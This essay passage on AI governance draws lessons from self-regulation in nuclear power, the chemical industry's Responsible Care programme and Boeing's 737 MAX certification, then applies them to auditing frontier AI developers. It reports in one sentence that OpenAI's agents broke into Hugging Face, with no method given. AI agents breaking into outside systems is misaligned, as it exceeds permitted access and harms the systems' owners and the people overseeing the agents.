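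The choice of auditors remains open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but her question is still fair. In October California passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, but the accord does not require the six companies to choose a validated auditor.

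## How self-regulation has worked in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and Boeing have all done some of their own safety checking, with very different results. After a serious accident in 1979, American reactor operators founded an inspection body that is widely credited with making their plants safer. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct, but those that signed it cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't. Boeing employees did much of the official safety checking on the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

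### Nuclear power: operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry recommended changes at the power companies and at their government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

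INPO is set up rather like the Frontier Model Forum. Its members fund it, and utility executives make up its board. An advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the nuclear industry, comments on its aims and methods, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Unlike the Forum, INPO inspects its members.

INPO regularly inspects every plant with teams that include experienced operators from other companies. Between visits it collects data on equipment, power output and unplanned events. Managers at a station with three reactors can compare them, and their head office can compare the station with the whole industry. If inspectors find a serious enough gap, they record it as an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also accredits training programmes and circulates lessons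 from accidents and near misses, so a valve failure at one plant can prompt checks at the others.

INPO grades each plant it evaluates from 1 (best) to 5 and does not publish the grades. This secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to the inspectors, but people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned company that covers property damage, decontamination and lost output, has also taken INPO's grades into account when setting premiums. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

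Devanney thinks the companies agreed to this because of the Price-Anderson Act, which requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. He calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks the industry recognized the danger after Three Mile Island. Operators had other reasons to care about each other's plants, since another accident could have turned the public against nuclear power altogether or brought tougher rules for everyone.

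The NRC can inspect any plant and order it to close. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. A manager who ignored INPO's inspectors could therefore face action by the NRC.

The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. He drew on well over 100 interviews and judged INPO a surprising success. He thought it helped that there were few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

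Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was changing its own rules at the same time. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group NEI, credits INPO along with the utilities' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator and the NRC's greater focus on the most serious risks.

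In 2026 the NRC was planning to inspect plants less often and put more staff on licensing, at the White House's direction. Ho Nieh of the NRC defended the plans by saying that the industry's safety culture was extremely robust, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Nieh had been on loan to INPO when Trump nominated him to the commission in 2025, according to a report published alongside the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. His confidence may be justified, but that culture developed under a regulator that inspected often. If the NRC inspects less because INPO works well, it may make INPO less effective.

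### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Nash, who studies industry codes like this one, argues that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

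Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or, according to King and Lenox, by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study.

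King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using the emissions reports that the law required factories to file with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so a simple total of pounds of pollution would have been misleading. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals, giving more weight to those for which the government treats smaller spills as emergencies. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

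They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. Suppose a typical plant emits 100 units one year and 80 the next, while another of the same size and type emits 130 and then 120. The second plant has cut its pollution but gone from 30 units above normal to 40, so it has improved less than its peers. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared members with non-members.

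Companies in the programme started out dirtier than others in the same branches of the industry, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox ran a stricter test, which compared each company with its own record over time. That test could detect an effect only among the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the study found no sign that membership made companies clean up faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

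The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member company could truthfully advertise large cuts to which the programme may have contributed nothing. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox's explanation was that companies could join to protect their reputations without doing the work. Membership also made good and bad companies look alike, which made it harder for outsiders to single out the worst. They acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and so looked dirtier than they were. The study also did not cover worker accidents, on which members may have done better.

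The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry had by then replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox, who presented follow-up research that year, still attributed the industry's cleaner record mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Basta, writing in a trade magazine, thought compulsory compliance and audits had put chemical companies ahead of other manufacturers. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, says a federal report credited his research with helping the programme fulfil its promise. The industry seems to have accepted that self-assessment was not enough, but tougher rules do not by themselves show that pollution fell.

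### Aviation: Boeing staff working for the regulator

Aviation differs from the other two cases because the government kept formal control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner, but it does not have enough engineers to check everything, and for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the work. Under a system it set up in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules.

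The FAA's system of delegating certification work to manufacturers was meant for routine, low-risk designs, so that its own engineers could focus on new or critical ones. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the plane was certified, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

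The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the airflow. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. In March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

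Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, while federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 one representative asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

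In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives agreed. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the plane's tail. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove the software from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

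The representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew, and they had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. A settlement of earlier safety cases, which took effect in January 2016, required the two most senior people in Boeing's unit to stop advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and risked having to pay another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The company had made more than $80 billion in gross profits over roughly the period of the violations.

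The committee was nearly as critical of the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a 2020 survey, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much.

Other official reviews reached similar conclusions. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its staff were independent enough. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reaction times even while the agency was recertifying the MAX after the crashes.

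In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve the people inside a manufacturer who do the delegated work, and company supervisors who interfere with them break the law. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. Before delegating certain safety decisions, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

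The law has not solved the problem. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) reviewed Boeing's factories and found that the FAA was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure.

### What separated success from failure

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties and outsiders who know enough to impose them. The three cases broadly support this view, though they are too few to prove it.

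| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Boeing before the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator able to step in | The NRC can inspect and close plants | Pollution laws applied, but no regulator enforced the codes | The FAA could refuse a certificate but lacked vital information |
| Shared exposure to one member's accident | Shared accident costs and reputation | Shared reputation | Little |
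| Penalties | Insurance costs, pressure from peers, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Fines that were tiny beside profits |
| Inspectors protected from commercial pressure | Visitors from other companies' plants | Companies assessed themselves | Boeing employees judged Boeing's work |

The Boeing case shows that a powerful regulator is not enough by itself. The FAA could have kept the MAX on the ground but did not know it needed to, and its managers were too willing to accept Boeing's view. The chemical case suggests that a shared reputation is not enough either, because an association can protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them without reducing the harm they cause.

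### Would the conditions hold for AI?

No American agency regulates AI as the NRC regulates nuclear power, because CAISI cannot stop a model's release. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market but has barely used its powers. The US government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June, but an agency that intervenes unpredictably is a poor substitute for the NRC, because it frightens companies without giving them a clear standard to meet.

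AI developers are somewhat exposed to each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators and politicians looked more closely at the whole industry. But the companies also compete for the same customers, which American nuclear utilities mostly did not do when they founded INPO, so one developer's accident may help its rivals.

Congress could make frontier AI developers pay jointly for very large damages, much as nuclear operators must. Google, for example, would then have a direct financial interest in how OpenAI isolates its tests. Shared liability would be harder to run for AI than for nuclear power, because a reactor meltdown is easy to trace to its source, but it may be impossible to prove which model helped a criminal write an attack program. Foreign developers that publish their models for anyone to download might also never pay.

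Penalties are the easiest condition to write into a rulebook but among the hardest for competitors to agree on. The Frontier Model Forum has none, and developers could escape any that the planned standards authority imposed by staying out of it. Competition law also limits how far rivals can punish each other, as King and Lenox noted of the chemical industry. INPO's strongest sanction was reporting members to the regulator, and an AI body could get round these limits in the same way if AI had a regulator.

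Insurers could help too, by charging more to developers that fail an inspection or by refusing to cover them. They would first have to believe that the inspections predict accidents.

Boeing's experience is the most useful warning about inspectors. The internal teams described in the White House accord will consist of company employees, like Boeing's unit, but without its official status or the protection from interference that Congress added in 2020. Developers will also choose and pay the accord's outside auditors. Congress could make it illegal to interfere with either group, and could require developers to pay into a common fund that someone else would use to hire the auditors. Borrowing inspectors from rival companies, as INPO does, would be harder in AI because an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn how it trains its models, while a visiting reactor operator would see few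 trade secrets.

AI also lacks good ways to measure safety. INPO's inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like and can compare a plant with many others over many years. Nobody has that kind of record for frontier models. Even mature standards can fail. Boeing and the FAA both said the 737 MAX met the FAA's rules. An AI company could likewise pass weak tests and still be unsafe.

Frontier models also change much faster than reactors. Developers release new versions every few months, and between releases they can give a model new tools or loosen its safeguards. Periodic inspections would miss many of these changes. Boeing's 2016 redesign shows what can go wrong when a product changes and the people approving it don't know about it. An INPO for AI would need to require developers to report significant changes and evaluators to repeat the affected tests.

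Outsiders would also need data to tell whether the scheme was working. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law made every sizeable chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. AI has no comparable public record, so if the new standards authority began work in 2027 and its members behaved no better than other developers, researchers would have little chance of finding out.
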